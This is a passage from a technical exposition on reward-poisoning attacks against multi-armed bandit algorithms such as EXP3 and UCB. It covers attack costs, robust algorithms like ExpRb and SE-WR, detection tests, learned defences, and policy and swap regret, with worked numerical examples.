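The attacker's budget also limits how much regret an attack can cause. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues mentioned earlier, a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) is enough to cause true regret of order T^(1−ε), with ε between 0 and 1/8.

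The worse arm has an average loss of 1/2. The better arm has an average loss of 1/2 − Δ, which the attacker raises to 1/2 + Δ. Let N be the number of times the learner draws the better arm, and let M√T be the learner's regret bound.

1. Each draw of the better arm adds Δ to the observed regret on average. The regret bound therefore gives Δ E[N] ≤ M√T, or E[N] ≤ M√T/Δ.
2. The attacker changes the loss only in these N rounds, and by at most 1 each time. The attack cost is therefore at most N.
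3. The attacker sets Δ = T^(−ε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that N reaches T^(1/2+2ε) is at most E[N]/T^(1/2+2ε), which is at most MT^(−ε). This goes to zero as T grows.
4. In all other runs, the attack cost is below T^(1/2+2ε), and the learner draws the worse arm in more than T − T^(1/2+2ε) rounds. Each of these draws adds T^(−ε) to the true regret on average, which gives a total of order T^(1−ε).

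The result for EXP3 follows because its regret bound of order √T holds for every table of losses, and therefore also on average when the losses are random.

With ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, Δ is about 0.25. The better arm has an average loss of about 0.25, which the attacker makes look like 0.75. EXP3 with the best learning rate then draws this arm at most about 6,600 times on average, while the budget T^0.7 is about 15,800. In runs where the number of draws, N, stays below the budget, the true regret is at least about 247,000, or nearly 0.25 per round.

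Markov's inequality guarantees such an outcome in only 58% of runs over this horizon. Because T^(−0.1) shrinks slowly, the guarantee doesn't reach 90% until T exceeds a trillion rounds.

The average cost gives a better picture of the attack. Suppose the losses are clicks and the attacker only ever deletes them. Each draw of the better arm then costs exactly 2Δ on average, and the expected total is

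E[C] = 2Δ E[N] ≤ 2M√T.

The gap Δ cancels out, so the bound on the average cost does not depend on it. For EXP3 over a million rounds, the average cost is at most about 3,330, and the cost stays within the budget of 15,800 in at least 79% of runs.

The gap Δ doesn't have to shrink as the horizon grows either. If the attacker fixes Δ at 0.25, the average cost is still at most 2M√T, but the true regret grows in proportion to T. Yang and colleagues' exponents therefore understate the damage an attacker can do with a budget slightly above order √T.

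### Regret without an attack sets the price

The same calculation works for any regret bound. If a learner's regret without an attack is at most R in every environment, an attacker can force true regret proportional to T at an average cost of at most 2R. Wang and colleagues state a general rule for stochastic bandits that an attack budget on the order of the learner's unattacked regret can make its true regret linear in T. They adapted the rule from a 2022 paper on linear bandits by He and co-authors and from Zuo's 2020 paper, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*.

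The same rule limits what any defence can achieve. A learner that makes this attack cost at least 60,000 on average over a million rounds must have regret of at least 30,000 in some environment with no attacker. The slowest version of EXP3 in the table above is roughly in line with this limit, with a minimum attack cost of 60,000 and a regret bound of 83,300.

Wang and colleagues use the rule to work out which regret bounds are possible when the learner doesn't know the attack budget C. Suppose an algorithm's true regret is at most of order T^α + C^β for every budget, with α between 1/2 and 1. Without an attack, its regret is of order T^α, so a budget of the same order can make it linear. At C = T^α, the bound is of order T^α + T^(αβ). This must be at least of order T, so β must be at least 1/α.

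A similar condition applies to bounds of the form T^α C^β, for budgets C of at least 1. At C = T^α, the bound equals T^(α+αβ). This exponent must be at least 1, so β must be at least 1/α − 1. For α = 1/2, the best possible bounds are √T + C² in the additive form and C√T in the multiplicative form.

This table shows the additive bound T^α + C^(1/α) for a million rounds, with all constant factors set to 1. "No limit" means the bound is at least a million, the largest regret possible.

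| α | No attack | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 11,000 | No limit | No limit |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 41,600 | No limit |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 32,100 | 41,600 | 247,000 |

The fastest learner does best when there is no attack, but a budget of 1,000 removes its guarantee. The slowest has about 32 times as much regret without an attack but still has a meaningful guarantee against a budget of 10,000. The table shows only what the rule permits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that an algorithm exists for every row. An algorithm that knows C in advance can do better, because the conditions apply only to a single bound that must hold for all budgets.

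The rule also separates attacks from corruption, where the adversary makes its changes before the learner draws an arm. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm for corruption has regret bounded by a power of log T plus a term proportional to the amount of corruption. No algorithm can have such a bound against attacks. If its unattacked regret were only a power of log T, an attacker with a budget of the same order could make its regret linear in T, while the bound would still be a power of log T.

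### Why UCB is so cheap to attack

UCB's regret grows only logarithmically when each arm has a fixed distribution, so the rule implies that a very small budget is enough to steer it. For rewards between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues gave an attack that needs a budget of order log T and proved that no attack with a lower-order budget can make UCB's true regret linear.

The proof of this minimum, like the lemma for EXP3, shows that the learner keeps trying every arm. UCB's margin for uncertainty about an arm grows slowly while the arm goes untried, so UCB eventually returns to it. For large enough t, UCB has chosen each arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has received. Over a million rounds, that is at least 13 times. If the attacker's changes total much less than log T, they barely shift an average over that many observations, and UCB still finds the best arm.

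UCB and EXP3 differ less over moderate horizons than the orders log T and √T suggest. Under the simple attack, with the losses from the first simulation and the margin that Rangi and colleagues use, UCB draws the other arm about 420 times in a million rounds, while a well-tuned EXP3 draws it roughly 1,700 times. Over 100 million rounds, the figures are about 590 and 17,000.

When payoffs have no fixed range, an attack on UCB can have an even lower cost. Zuo (2020) explains the idea in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, an earlier version of the same paper, using an attacker who knows the horizon. UCB begins by trying each arm once. The attacker lowers each rival's first payoff by a large amount, enough to outweigh the margin for uncertainty until the end of the run. With high probability, UCB never picks a rival again.

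An attacker can alter payoffs less in total by making one large change than by making many small ones. If payoffs have standard deviation σ, the margin after n draws is 3σ√(log T/n). The attacker must lower the average of n payoffs by at least this much, which takes a total change of about 3σ√(n log T). This total is smallest when n is 1. For a million rounds and σ = 1, the attacker must then lower the payoff by about 11 to cover the margin, plus enough to make up the rival's true advantage over the target.

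An attacker who doesn't know the horizon T can make a larger change to the reward each time UCB returns to a rival arm. Zuo proved that this keeps the total change close to order √(log T), and that no attack on UCB can achieve a lower order. In simulations with a million rounds, σ = 1 and a true gap of 1 between the arms, the total change was about 16 and UCB never drew the rival more than twice. The attack that Jun and colleagues had designed for UCB needed a total change of about 242 in the same setting.

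This saving is not possible when rewards must stay between 0 and 1. No single report can then outweigh the margin, so the attacker has to wait until enough draws have reduced it. This takes on the order of log T draws, as in Rangi and colleagues' result, so that result is the fairer comparison with EXP3 under Ma and Zhou's rules.

Forced exploration can also raise the attacker's cost. In the version of ε-greedy that Zuo analyses, random choices return the algorithm to the better arm on the order of log T times. Each unaltered payoff from that arm would help restore its average, so the attacker has to keep altering them. Zuo proved a minimum cost of order log T for this algorithm, even when the attacker can make changes of any size.

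The later version of the paper shows that Thompson sampling can be steered at a cost close to order √(log T), even though it chooses at random. Its random choices depend on its estimates, so it stops returning to an arm that looks bad enough. This makes it an exception to the earlier version's suggestion that UCB might be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms in general.

The rule that faster learners can be attacked with less tampering also has an exception. The rule assumes that an attacker can make one arm look worse without affecting what the learner infers about the others, which isn't always possible in the linear problems that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues studied.

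## Algorithms built to withstand altered losses

Yang and colleagues built ExpRb from EXP3 for a known attack budget Φ. It gives up some performance when nobody is attacking to limit the regret an attacker can cause.

### How ExpRb protects rarely chosen arms

ExpRb works with rewards, so a click counts as 1. Like EXP3, it divides each reward by the probability of choosing that arm, so an attacker who deletes a reward lowers the arm's estimate more if the arm is rarely chosen. If the shop shows the kettle half the time, a click adds 2 to the kettle's estimated total reward, and deleting the click removes 2. If the shop shows the kettle only 1% of the time, deleting one click removes 100.

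Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why only an attacker who moves after the draw can exploit the factor of 100. An attacker who moves before the draw can change the kettle's reward, but the change has no effect in the 99 rounds out of 100 when the shop shows the toaster, which on average cancels that factor. An attacker who waits for the draw can use its whole budget in the rounds when the kettle appears.

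ExpRb compensates by adding a bonus to the reward of an arm whose probability has reached a new low. Each round runs as follows.

1. ExpRb computes the selection probabilities from the weights and mixes in a small share η of uniform choice, so that no arm's probability falls below η/K.
2. It draws an arm and compares the arm's current probability p with a stored number q. This number starts at 1 and tracks the lowest probability at which ExpRb has drawn that arm.
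3. If p is below q, the bonus is δ(t) = min{γ(1 − p/q), 1}. Otherwise it is zero.
4. If p is below q, ExpRb lowers q to p or to (1 − 1/γ)q, whichever is higher.
5. It divides the reward plus the bonus by p and updates the arm's weight.

The parameter γ determines how much tampering ExpRb allows for. Suppose γ is 1,000 and the kettle's q is 0.02. If ExpRb draws the kettle at a probability of 0.01999, the bonus is 0.5, which adds about 25 to the kettle's estimated total. At a probability of 0.01, the formula gives 500, so the bonus is capped at 1. A bonus of 1 is enough to cover one round of tampering, because the attacker can't remove more than 1 per round. ExpRb then lowers q by only 0.1%, and the next draws of the kettle also get bonuses.

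With γ set to the attacker's budget, Φ = 1,000, these bonuses have added at least γ(1/q − 1) = 99,000 to the kettle's estimated total by the time q has fallen to 0.01. The attacker could have removed at most Φ/q = 100,000. The bonuses therefore offset nearly all the damage the attacker could have done, and the shortfall of at most 1,000 doesn't change the order of the regret bound.

The bonuses themselves are much smaller than their effect on the estimates. Each arm's bonuses add up to at most γ log(1/q), or about 4,600 in this example. Since q can't fall below η/K, the total for all arms is at most γK log(K/η). When γ = Φ, Yang and colleagues' regret bound is of order

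√(TK log K) + KΦ log T.

For two arms and a million rounds, the constants in their proof give a regret bound of about 4,100 + 16Φ, or about 20,000 for a budget of Φ = 1,000.

Overestimating the budget keeps the guarantee valid but weakens it, while underestimating the budget removes it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) likewise notes that a known upper limit on the budget is enough for its algorithm.

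Yang and colleagues tested ExpRb against an attacker who set the best arm's reward to zero at every draw until the budget ran out. Over 100 runs, EXP3's average regret rose sharply once the budget reached about √T, while ExpRb tolerated larger budgets.

### ExpRb under the hijacking attack

Ma and Zhou ran their attacks on ExpRb with three assumed budgets. In the first example, the target's loss was always 0.5 and the other arm's was 0. In the second, the target's loss was always 1 and the attacker used the capped rule with ε = 0.25. The table shows the results for a million rounds, with EXP3 for comparison.

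| Learner and assumed budget | Target share, first example | Attack cost | Target share, second example | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, T^0.5 = 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, T^0.7 ≈ 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, T^0.9 ≈ 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

For the first example, the paper gives the number of times ExpRb chose the target arm as 9.83, 8.97 and 6.32 million, all more than the number of rounds. The correct figures are 983,000, 897,000 and 632,000. The attack costs confirm this, because each choice of the other arm adds exactly 1 to the attack cost in this example.

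Ma and Zhou conclude from the second example that ExpRb failed to defend against their attack. But the attack cost exceeded the assumed budget in all six runs, by a factor of 140 in one, so the results don't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem. Ma and Zhou acknowledge that their attacker has no fixed budget and that ExpRb's guarantee therefore doesn't apply directly.

Over long horizons, the simple attack must exceed the assumed budget Φ. When Φ is T^0.7 or T^0.9, ExpRb is still a no-regret algorithm, so the attack eventually makes it choose the target in nearly every round. If the target is worse by a fixed gap, the true regret then grows in proportion to T, which ExpRb's theorem rules out for any attacker who stays within Φ.

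The 50.7% in the second example is weak evidence of hijacking, since choosing between two arms at random would give 50%. The attacker's rule was also a poor match for this learner. A gap of t^(−1/4) is wide enough when regret grows more slowly than T^(3/4), but with Φ = T^0.9, ExpRb's regret bound is of order T^0.9 log T. The learner still did badly, with a true regret of about 507,000.

Ma and Zhou report no runs of ExpRb without an attack, so their results don't show how much of the target's share the attacker caused. The bonuses alone make ExpRb return to bad arms. In the first example, the arms' observed losses differ by 0.5 with or without the attack, but the attack switches which arm looks better. Summing the average bonuses over a million rounds, ignoring random fluctuations, suggests that ExpRb with Φ = T^0.9 chooses the worse-looking arm about 370,000 times. In the attacked run,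 it chose the worse-looking arm 368,000 times.

Without an attack, the target arm looks worse and would still get about 37% of the rounds. The attack would have raised this to 63%. With Φ = T^0.7, the same estimate gives an increase from about 10% to 90%. A large assumed budget therefore weakens the attacker's influence mainly by making ExpRb less responsive to all losses, including genuine ones.

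### A newer defence for adversarial losses

Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, also needs to know the budget, which they write as C. It is for linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each arm and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The environment may choose new weights each round after seeing the learner's earlier choices.

CRW-FTRL gives each arm a radius that never decreases and that grows when the algorithm has little information about the arm. It scales its estimates so that changing an observed reward by c shifts any arm's estimate by at most a constant times c times that arm's radius, whichever arm the learner drew. If the attacker's changes total at most C over the whole run, they can therefore shift an arm's estimate by at most a constant times C times its final radius. The algorithm gives each arm a credit at least this large, much as ExpRb gives larger bonuses to arms whose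 probability has been very low.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order √(dT log K) + dC with high probability. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues had proved that dC is unavoidable. The previous best bound for this problem had a first term of order √(d³T). For K unrelated arms, d is about K, so the new bound has the same form as ExpRb's. It improves on ExpRb's by holding with high probability and against adaptive environments.

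Both guarantees limit only regret, so an attacker can still promote an arm that ties with the best one or is only slightly worse.

### Wider margins for stochastic bandits

When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the learner can compare arms by their average rewards. An attacker with budget C can shift the average of N rewards by at most C/N. SE-WR, an elimination algorithm that Wang and colleagues analyse, adds C/N to its margin for random error.

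SE-WR starts with all arms as candidates and tries each of them equally often. It drops an arm when its average reward is lower than the best average by more than

2(√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. Suppose 60% of visitors would click on the kettle and 50% on the toaster, and let δ be K/T. Over a million rounds with C = 0, SE-WR drops the toaster after showing each product about 11,300 times, ignoring random fluctuations. With C = 1,000 it needs about 41,700 displays of each, even if nobody attacks. An attacker who uses the full budget against the kettle can raise this to about 55,000.

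The protection can fail completely if the attacker exceeds the assumed budget. If C is 1,000 and the attacker deletes every click on the kettle, SE-WR drops the kettle after about 5,600 displays. By then the attacker has deleted about 3,400 clicks and can stop, because SE-WR never tries the kettle again. The shop ends up with about 99,000 fewer clicks than if it had always shown the kettle.

SE-WR's regret is at most of order Σ (log T)/Δₐ + KC, where Δₐ is arm a's gap to the best arm and the sum covers all worse arms. Wang and colleagues prove that the KC term is unavoidable. In their proof, one arm gives a small reward r and the others give nothing. The attacker can report zero for the first C/r draws of the good arm. The learner must therefore try about half the arms that many times before it has an even chance of finding the good one, and each wrong choice adds r to the regret, so the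 total is of order KC. Corruption before the draw adds regret only of order C′, without the factor K.

Wang and colleagues also present two algorithms that don't require the budget as an input. PE-WR runs in phases that double in length, and it assumes a smaller budget in later phases. For two arms and a million rounds, it assumes a budget of 500 for about the first 2,000 rounds, then halves it in each phase, down to 1 in the last. It may wrongly drop the best arm in a late phase, but the larger budgets assumed earlier ensure that a nearly equal arm remains. Its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², apart from logarithmic factors.

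The other algorithm, MS-SE-WR, runs about log₂ T copies of a variant of SE-WR with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which copy to follow. Its regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3), depending on how it selects the copy, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of arms, PE-WR has the better bound up to a budget of about T^(4/9), or about 460 for a million rounds. The T^(2/3) version of MS-SE-WR has the better bound for larger budgets.

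*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported the same C² penalty in linear bandits when the budget is unknown. It also describes a case in which the learner doesn't need to know the budget. If the learner sees information about each visitor before choosing, and visitors vary enough, an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best is robust to attacks, even without deliberate exploration.

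The guarantees for these elimination algorithms require stochastic rewards. If the kettle sells better in winter and the toaster in summer, SE-WR may drop the toaster in winter and never show it again. In an adversarial problem, this can cause regret proportional to T even without an attacker.

### Why random choice no longer helps

Earlier defences against corruption, such as those of Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, rely on random choice, as EXP3 does. Wang and colleagues conclude that these defences do not work against an attacker who acts after the algorithm has made its random choice.

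The same problem affects Tsallis-INF, an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that replaces EXP3's exponential weights with a different formula. Its regret is of order √(KT) for any losses and only logarithmic in T when one arm beats the others by a fixed gap. It also tolerates corruption without needing the budget as an input. Yang and colleagues suggest it should have lower regret than ExpRb in adversarial problems that keep such a gap. But its guarantee depends on the corruption measure C′, which is a million in Ma and Zhou's first example, so the guarantee gives no protection there.

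Hijacking Tsallis-INF requires less total change to the losses than hijacking EXP3. Under the simple attack, the target arm's altered loss is at least ρ lower than every other arm's in each round, a condition under which Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret. It therefore chooses other arms only on the order of K log T/ρ² times, and the total change to the losses is at most of that order.

Some newer defences also assume the weaker adversary. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) lets the adversary know the learner's selection probabilities but not which arm the learner draws.

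### Checking some of the rewards

A learner can avoid the limits on these defences if it has some data that the attacker can't alter. Rangi and colleagues let the learner check the true reward in any round, for example through a secure channel or an audit. They prove that, in a stochastic bandit with fixed gaps, order log T checks in expectation are enough to restore logarithmic regret however much the attacker changes, and that no algorithm can restore it with a smaller order of checks.

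Rangi and colleagues propose Secure-ETC, an algorithm that explores until it can identify the best arm and then commits to it. If the arms are nearly equal, Secure-ETC may still be exploring when the horizon ends. To avoid this problem, they also propose Secure-UCB, a version of UCB.

A fixed limit of B checks gives weaker protection, because B checks can't reliably reveal gaps much smaller than 1/√B. Missing such a gap can cause regret of order T/√B, which is 10,000 for 10,000 checks in a million rounds. Rangi and colleagues designed Secure-BARBAR for this case. Its regret is of order min{C, T/√B}, ignoring logarithmic factors, but only against an adversary who moves before the draw. They leave the case of the stronger attacker open.

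Checks can also protect EXP3, without any assumption about distributions. Suppose the shop checks each visit with probability v, chosen independently of everything else, and updates its weights only after checked visits. If it divides each checked loss by both v and the selection probability, the estimate is still correct on average. The noise term in the proof of EXP3's regret bound grows by a factor of 1/v, and the best bound becomes √(2TK log K/v). Checking 10% of a million visits gives a bound of about 5,270 on the true regret, compared with 1,665 when every loss is genuine.

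An attacker who can alter only unchecked losses then cannot influence the shop's choices, even when two products tie. The defence fails if the attacker changes the real outcome, as in network flooding, because the checked delay really is long.

### What a detector can test

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test for detecting attacks on stochastic bandits. After each round, the learner calculates every arm's average reward with a margin for random error. If the ranges calculated for one arm at different times have no value in common, the test reports an attack. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen δ.

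In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test usually detected the attack that Jun and colleagues designed for UCB. Zhiwei Wang and his co-authors also designed an attack that avoids detection. Whether it can succeed against UCB depends on how far the reward of the first arm drawn exceeds the target's average. They do not specify what the learner should do after an alarm.

Their payoffs have no lowest value, so an attacker can't report the worst one from the first round. When losses are between 0 and 1, Ma and Zhou's simple attack reports a loss of 1 every time a non-target arm is drawn, so the arm's average never changes and the test can't detect anything. The capped attack is easier to notice if the target's true loss is always 1, because the target's reported loss rises gradually from 0 towards 1. In that case, with two arms, δ = 0.05 and the margin for rewards between 0 and 1, the test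 would raise an alarm after the target had been drawn about 12,000 times.

In an adversarial problem, however, such an alarm shows only that the losses have changed over time, as they would if a product went out of fashion. No test that uses only the reported losses can distinguish tampering from genuine change, because any table of altered losses could also be genuine. Detecting tampering requires outside evidence, such as verified losses.

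Detecting tampering this way takes far fewer checks than learning from checked losses alone. If an attacker deletes 2,500 kettle clicks over a million visits and the shop checks a random 1% of visits, the shop should find about 25 discrepancies, and one is enough to reveal tampering if the checks are reliable.

### Learned defences

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a defence instead of designing one by hand. They start with a transformer (the type of neural network behind large language models) that predicts the best arm from a record of past choices and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed on a new problem, so it adapts only through this record, a process called in-context learning.

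The model then trains together with a set of attackers on 200 bandit problems. The attackers learn to lower the model's true reward, and the model learns to name the best arm despite the altered rewards. Training requires someone to supply the correct answer for each problem.

The tests run for 500 rounds with five arms whose average rewards are between 0 and 1, and the attackers alter a random 40% of rewards. The table gives the total true regret. "Fixed" attackers always shift an arm's reward by the same amount, while "adaptive" attackers respond to the learner's past choices. The attackers in both columns were trained against the new model. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

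| Learner | No attack | Fixed attackers | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Model trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Original model | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| UCB that discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no advantage over Thompson sampling once the attacker could adapt. Training against adaptive attackers helped much more, but increased regret when there was no attack.

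The attackers in these tests had less control than Ma and Zhou's attacker, who can alter every reward from arms other than the target. The tested attackers could not choose which rounds to alter, so about 60% of every arm's observed rewards were genuine. The altered rewards could also fall far outside the usual range, which makes them easier to recognise. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test attackers who promote a chosen arm, and they give no regret guarantee.

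The algorithms in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) protect the choice of arms by favouring one over another only when the data justify it. They widen the margins in this comparison to allow for a known attack budget C. As data accumulate, the attacker's possible effect on the estimates shrinks in proportion to C/t. A seller whose product ties with a rival's would then have only a very small probability of getting preferential treatment with a budget of that size. The paper leaves unknown budgets to future work.

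## Stronger definitions of regret

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single arm on the same table of losses. Two stricter definitions have been proposed for opponents who exploit its weaknesses. Policy regret accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to other choices, and swap regret compares the learner with a larger set of alternatives. Low swap regret protects a learner from an opponent who manipulates it through real losses, but neither definition protects it from an attacker who alters the losses it sees.

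### Policy regret

An adaptive opponent, such as a rival that responds to the shop's home page with price cuts, can make today's loss depend on earlier choices. To allow for this, we write the loss in round t as ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), a function of all the learner's choices so far. To calculate ordinary regret against an arm a, we replace only the current choice with a and keep the earlier ones. To calculate policy regret, we replace all of them:

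E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

The second sum is the total loss the learner would have incurred by choosing arm a in every round, including the effect of any price cuts those choices would have provoked. If the losses are oblivious, earlier choices don't affect them, so the two kinds of regret are equal.

Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Their adversary targets any arm that the learner picks in the first round with some positive probability p. Every arm has a loss of 0 in that round. In all later rounds, every arm has a loss of 1 if the learner picked the targeted arm in the first round, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always choosing some other arm would give a loss of 0. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), or about 500,000 for EXP3 with two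 arms and a million rounds. The ordinary regret is zero because all arms have the same loss in every round.

They also describe an adversary aimed at EXP3 itself. It computes EXP3's selection probabilities from the learner's past choices and sets each arm's loss equal to that arm's current probability. EXP3 divides the loss it observes by the same probability, so the estimated loss of the drawn arm is always 1, and every draw reduces the drawn arm's weight by the same factor. Since EXP3 draws the arm with the larger weight more often, the weights stay nearly equal. With two arms, each has a loss of about 0.5 per round, and EXP3 loses at least 500,000 over a million rounds.

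A learner who always chose the kettle would lose far less against this adversary, because the kettle's weight in the adversary's copy of EXP3 would fall every round and its loss would fall too. At a learning rate of 0.00083, the learner's total loss would be about 830. EXP3's policy regret is therefore at least 499,000, although its ordinary regret is still within the bound of 1,665.

Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary has bounded memory, meaning that each loss depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues give a method that works with any no-regret algorithm. It divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds. The algorithm draws one arm at the start of each batch, and the learner chooses that arm in every round of the batch. The algorithm then receives the batch's average loss and updates once.

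The method works because the adversary soon forgets earlier batches. After the first m rounds of a batch, it remembers only the arm that the learner is choosing now, so the losses are the same as if the learner had chosen that arm from the beginning. If the original algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Here τR(T/τ) is the regret over T/τ batches of τ rounds each, mT/τ covers the rounds in which the adversary still remembers the previous batch, and the final τ covers an incomplete batch at the end. For EXP3, τR(T/τ) is of order √(Tτ), so longer batches increase this term and reduce mT/τ. The best length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). For two arms, a million rounds and a memory of one round, the batches are about 71 rounds long and the bound is about 28,200.

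Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could do better. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that none can by more than logarithmic factors. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013), even a learner who sees every arm's loss can't avoid regret of order T^(2/3).

Policy regret can conflict with ordinary regret, so it isn't simply a stricter version of it, despite its motivation. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no learner can keep both low. If the learner's previous two choices were the same, its loss is 0.5 for repeating that choice and 0 for switching. If they differed, its loss is 1 whatever it chooses. Always choosing the same arm gives a loss of 0.5 per round and no policy regret. Its ordinary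 regret over T rounds is T/2, however, because switching in any single round would have reduced that round's loss to 0. A learner can keep ordinary regret low only by incurring a loss of 1 in nearly every round, which makes its policy regret grow in proportion to T.

This conflict depends on an opponent that follows a peculiar rule. The same paper proves that it doesn't arise when two players in a game both use stable no-regret algorithms, such as EXP3. An algorithm is stable if its selection probabilities change little when the other player's last few moves change.

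### Exploitation through real losses

An opponent can also exploit a learner without reacting to its choices or falsifying anything. Suppose the opponent is another player in a repeated game who moves each round without seeing the learner's current draw. The two choices together determine the learner's loss and the opponent's payoff.

Such an opponent can exploit mean-based learners, which rarely pick an arm whose total loss so far is clearly higher than another arm's. More exactly, whenever the difference exceeds γT, the learner picks the worse arm with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows. The totals include rounds in which the learner didn't pick the arm, so a bandit algorithm has to estimate them. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) introduced this class and showed that it includes variants of EXP3.

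In that paper's auctions, the learner is a buyer and its arms are possible bids. The seller first offers low prices, so that one bid builds up a good record, and then raises the prices. The buyer keeps making that bid until another bid's record is as good. With the right schedule of prices, the seller can collect nearly all of what the goods are worth to the buyer.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, constructed a simple game that shows the same weakness. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, works through the game for a learner that always picks the arm with the best total. The learner has three arms, and the opponent has two moves. The table gives the learner's loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, followed by the opponent's payoff.

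| Opponent's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.45, 0 | 1, −2 | 0.5, −2 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, −2 | 0.5, 2 |

The opponent earns 2 points when it plays Down and the learner chooses Right, so it wants this outcome. But Middle is the learner's best answer to Down. If the opponent plays randomly and chooses Down more than half the time, a learner that knows this chooses Middle, and the opponent loses 2 points per round. If the opponent plays Up between 50% and about 91% of the time, the learner chooses Right, but the opponent's average payoff is at most 0. Above 91%, the learner chooses Left and the opponent gets 0.

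The Stackelberg value is the most an opponent can earn per round by committing to a fixed mix of moves. In this game it is 0. Against a mean-based learner, the opponent can earn more by playing Up for the first half of the game and Down for the second. The next table shows each arm's total loss over a million rounds.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 225,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
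| 550,000 | 275,000 | 500,000 | 275,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 725,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The learner chooses Left during the first half because it has the lowest total loss. After the opponent switches to Down, Left's total stays below Right's for another 50,000 rounds, and then the learner moves to Right. Middle now has a loss of 0 in every round, but it accumulated a loss of 500,000 in the first half. Right doesn't reach that total until the last round, so the learner stays on Right. The opponent therefore earns 2 points in each of 450,000 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game, compared with the Stackelberg value of 0.

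The learner has no regret at the end of this game. It lost 225,000 in the first half, 50,000 while it stayed with Left, and 225,000 on Right. The total is 500,000, which is what it would have lost by always choosing Middle or always choosing Right. Policy regret doesn't reveal the exploitation either, because the opponent follows a fixed schedule, which makes the two kinds of regret equal.

In *Mean-Based Algorithms*, Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove that the regret in this game grows more slowly than T for any mean-based learner, even with periods when two totals are nearly equal. They also show that EXP3 is mean-based and no-regret if its learning rate is t^(−1/3) and it chooses at random with probability t^(−1/4). This version learns slowly, with a regret bound of order T^(11/12). They could not establish whether EXP3 is mean-based under a more common setting, in which both quantities shrink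 like √(log t/t).

Neither property implies the other. Durmann and Kleber construct a mean-based learner whose regret grows in proportion to T, by having it choose badly whenever the totals are too close for the definition to apply. They argue that mean-based learners are predictable, which needn't be a disadvantage, and cite games in which both players gain from this predictability. In the game above, though, the learner could have avoided 225,000 of its losses by replacing every choice of Right with Middle. Ordinary regret doesn't measure this improvement because it only considers replacing all the learner's choices with the same action.

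### Swap regret

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each arm. A swap rule φ assigns an arm φ(a) to every arm a, for example "Middle whenever the learner chose Right, and otherwise no change". The learner's swap regret is its loss minus the loss under the best such rule:

max over φ of E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(φ(aₜ)) ].

A rule may send every arm to the same replacement, so swap regret is at least as large as ordinary regret. In the game above, ordinary regret is zero and swap regret is 225,000.

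This can't happen to a no-swap-regret learner. While it chooses Right and the opponent plays Down, each round adds 0.5 to the gain from replacing Right with Middle. To keep that gain small, the learner has to stop choosing Right long before the end. Hartline explains that the learner in effect keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it chose Right. Middle's bad results from the first half aren't in that record, because the learner was choosing Left then. If the learner then moves to Middle, the opponent loses 2 points per round.

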